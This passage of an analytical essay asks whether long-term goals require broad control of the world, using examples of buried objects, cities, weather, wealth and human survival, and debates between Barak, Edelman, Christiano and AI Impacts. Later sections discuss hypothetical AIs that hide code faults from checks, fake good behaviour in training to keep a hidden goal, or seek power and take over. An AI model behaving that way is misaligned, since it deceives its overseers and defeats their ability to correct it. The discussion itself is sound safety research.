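| Keep a buried, corrosion-proof object in place for a million years | Nearly everything that happens on the surface | Almost nothing | The choice of site, and whether anyone has a reason to dig there |
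| Preserve a city's exact layout for 500 years | Most booms, slumps and changes of resident | Decay and rebuilding | Planning law, money for repairs, and whoever enforces the rules |
| Hold the most wealth in 50 years | Very little, because gains and losses compound | Investments, as markets and rivals change | Property, the rules that protect it, and perhaps the rivals |
| Ensure that humanity survives | Most elections, recessions and wars | Defences against new dangers | The few events that could kill everyone |

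The buried object comes from a footnote by Tarsney, who uses it to show that trivial differences can last an extremely long time. Someone who buries such an object deep underground can be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million years and would not have been there otherwise. Tarsney makes the same point about a teapot in a stable orbit around the Sun.

"In place" has to mean fixed relative to the surrounding rock, since a continent that drifts three centimetres a year moves 30 kilometres in a million years. If the site is stable, the main threat is that someone digs the object up. If the chance of that is one in ten million each year, the object has about a 90% chance of staying put for a million years. If the chance is one in 100,000, it will almost certainly be dug up before then. The agent can reduce this risk on the first day by burying a worthless object in worthless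 rock and telling nobody, after which the goal needs no further attention.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that no long-term goal can stay narrow. A defender of the claim could reply that the agent might want more certainty. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% would require making digging ten times less likely, and an agent that wanted the highest possible probability would always have more miners to control. How much of the world the agent tries to control therefore depends on how much certainty it demands and what else it values, as in Thorstad's example of the bank.

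Preserving a city's layout is harder because the layout does not sustain itself. Japan's bombed cities returned to their old relative sizes, but a city can keep its size while owners replace every building. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings and owners would replace or alter 0.5% of them each year. Without controls, only about 8% of the buildings would be unchanged after 500 years. To keep them all, an authority would have to prevent or reverse about 50 changes a year, and if it succeeded 99% of the time, 250 changes would still get through over the 500 years. The authority would also have to last that long, and if it had a 1% chance of losing power each year, its chance of doing so would be less than 1%.

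Someone who only wanted the city to have its present layout in the year 2526 would have an easier task. They could store copies of the plans in several places and leave the rebuilding until the last few decades, just as an economy on the growth turnpike converts to ships or hospitals only near the end. But someone would then need to have both the power and the desire to rebuild the city.

Controlling the weather would take even more constant attention. The research group AI Impacts notes in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, although nobody can predict it more than about ten days ahead. They have to adjust what they do every day because the uncertainty keeps growing. If a disturbance doubles every two days, it is about 1.4 times as large after one day and about 33,000 times as large after 30, so small corrections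 are enough only if they are frequent.

Keeping a region dry for a century would take about 36,500 daily corrections, instruments across much of the world and an organisation to run them. The controller would need to know a great deal about the present but almost nothing about the distant future, such as the weather in 2126. It would have to keep making corrections throughout, because the weather would soon leave the chosen state without them.

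The goal of holding the most wealth in 50 years has the shortest horizon of the four but perhaps the widest footprint. Suppose two equally skilled investors each earn returns that vary independently by about 20% from year to year, and one starts with 10% more money. The richer one has about a 63% chance of being ahead after one year, but only about 52% after 50 years. As in a random walk, the early lead does not fade, but luck soon matters much more. To improve the odds, the investor would have to keep finding better investments, watch for new industries and changes in the law, and perhaps try to hold rivals back.

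Much of what the agent must track and control comes from wanting the *most* wealth. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world has to worry about every other rich person, but can ignore most of them if they only want their grandchildren to be comfortable. Tarsney notes that people who establish family fortunes may be able to predict the effects on their heirs better than chance, even many generations ahead.

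Most events do not affect whether humanity survives, but one failure is enough to end humanity. For a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years, the risk of extinction must average about 1% per century. For a 90% chance of surviving a million years, the risk must average about one in 95,000 per century.

A longer horizon brings in more dangers. Suppose that one kind of disaster happens every 100 million years on average. The chance that it strikes within 50 years is one in two million, which most planners could reasonably ignore, but the chance within a million years is about 1%. Such dangers are still a small fraction of everything that happens. People or governments control some of them, however, and an agent determined to remove every risk might want to control all of those people and governments.

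### When nobody can see far enough ahead

An agent might also want general resources because it can't make detailed plans for the distant future. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that chaos limits the advantage of superior long-term planning. A sophisticated model predicts the near future much better than a simple rule of thumb, but forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, until the best model does no better than the rule and extra intelligence brings little benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that a company run by an AI would have a large advantage over one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers.

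Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. But the executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, who score about three standard deviations above average.

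In the same data, chief executives of larger companies have higher scores, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at those with 250 or more. This suggests that intelligence does help with larger and more complicated organisations, although more successful companies may have a wider choice of candidates. The data cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about an agent far outside it.

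Another explanation from AI Impacts is that leaders also need other traits, such as charisma. If few people have both high intelligence and great charisma, companies will have to accept less of one to get more of the other. AI Impacts also thinks that doing as well as possible over long horizons may still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find, even though the benefit of each extra unit of intelligence declines. On this view, the gap between a superintelligent AI and humans with narrow AI tools may be smaller than people expect but is probably not close to zero, since humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

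AI Impacts explains that no pinball player, however intelligent, can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. But a better player could react faster, or aim the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. An agent may likewise be able to avoid situations that nobody can predict, or make them more predictable by controlling them.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that chaos erases the past only in systems that stay within a limited range. Wealth and technology have grown for a long time and are still far from any physical limit, so a planner may gain from looking far ahead. Barak replied that simple methods can predict such trends about as well as complicated ones, and that the rest is noise.

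Barak and Edelman hope that people can rely on AIs with short-term goals. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, objected that training might produce long-term goals by accident, even if no AI plans better than people. Suppose a company rewards an AI for code that appears to work, and the AI learns to hide faults from the company's checks. Months later, the company discovers some of this and trains the AI not to do it again. That training might make the AI honest, or it might teach the AI to look far enough ahead to make sure nobody ever finds out. Christiano put the chance that this kind of tampering would become a significant problem at 40%, which he called a wild guess.

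An AI could also start with an arbitrary long-term goal and behave well during training to keep the training from changing that goal. Edelman answered that this would have to happen extremely consistently to make short-term AIs a poor alternative. Christiano agreed that the situation would be better if it happened less consistently, but thought that people might still be unable to tell the safe systems from the others.

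In both of Christiano's stories, the AI pursues a distant goal with short-term skills. It can see that people might soon correct it, or that money and computers would be useful later, without knowing what the world will be like in 50 years. Poor foresight can make resources more attractive, because an agent that doesn't know which opportunities will arise has reason to prepare for many of them. Barak answered that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would be one more power-seeking actor in a world that already has many. This is somewhat reassuring about a single AI, but less so about many AIs with similar aims.

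### Whether washing out depends on ability

Tarsney thinks an agent who knew the chance of every outcome would need only ordinary human powers to shape the far future. The agent couldn't know how chance events would turn out, but could compare every possible course of action. They might, for example, write a book of exact instructions for the people and institutions that matter most. The book would include revolutionary theorems, scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that came true, to persuade those people to follow it.

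No real agent could measure the present precisely enough to know all these chances. AI Impacts uses this point against stories in which an AI takes over the world with a single remark. In one such story, the remark slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a long chain of events that ends with machines that can kill everyone. Some link in that chain will depend on a chaotic process, and no intelligence can predict what happens after it.

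Part of the book would not depend on such chains. A theorem is true regardless of the weather, and language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, as de Neufville notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The instructions would be harder to write, because their effects would have to last for centuries after the first readers died.

Greater ability helps much more with making things last than with forecasting a chaotic system. Even vastly better measurements extend a weather forecast by only a few weeks. But safeguards that cut an institution's yearly chance of collapse to a tenth make its expected life ten times as long. A very capable agent might therefore know almost as little as anyone else about the details of 2126 and still be much better at preserving something until then.

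AI systems now forecast near-future events about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

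The questions in the Metaculus contest came from May to August 2026, and results over a few months are a poor guide to forecasts over decades. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead but stayed above it. He knows of no large set of forecasts for more than a century ahead. Forecasters also learn from feedback. They can get hundreds of results a year from questions that resolve within months, but they have to wait until 2056 for the result of a question about that year. Forecasts for the same distant year are not independent tests either, since one unexpected world war could make most of them wrong.

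Forecasting contests are especially bad at testing the estimates that matter most for a goal like human survival. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 10,000. If the year passes without one, both receive almost the same score. But over 1,000 years, the first estimate implies a 37% chance of avoiding the catastrophe and the second implies 90%.
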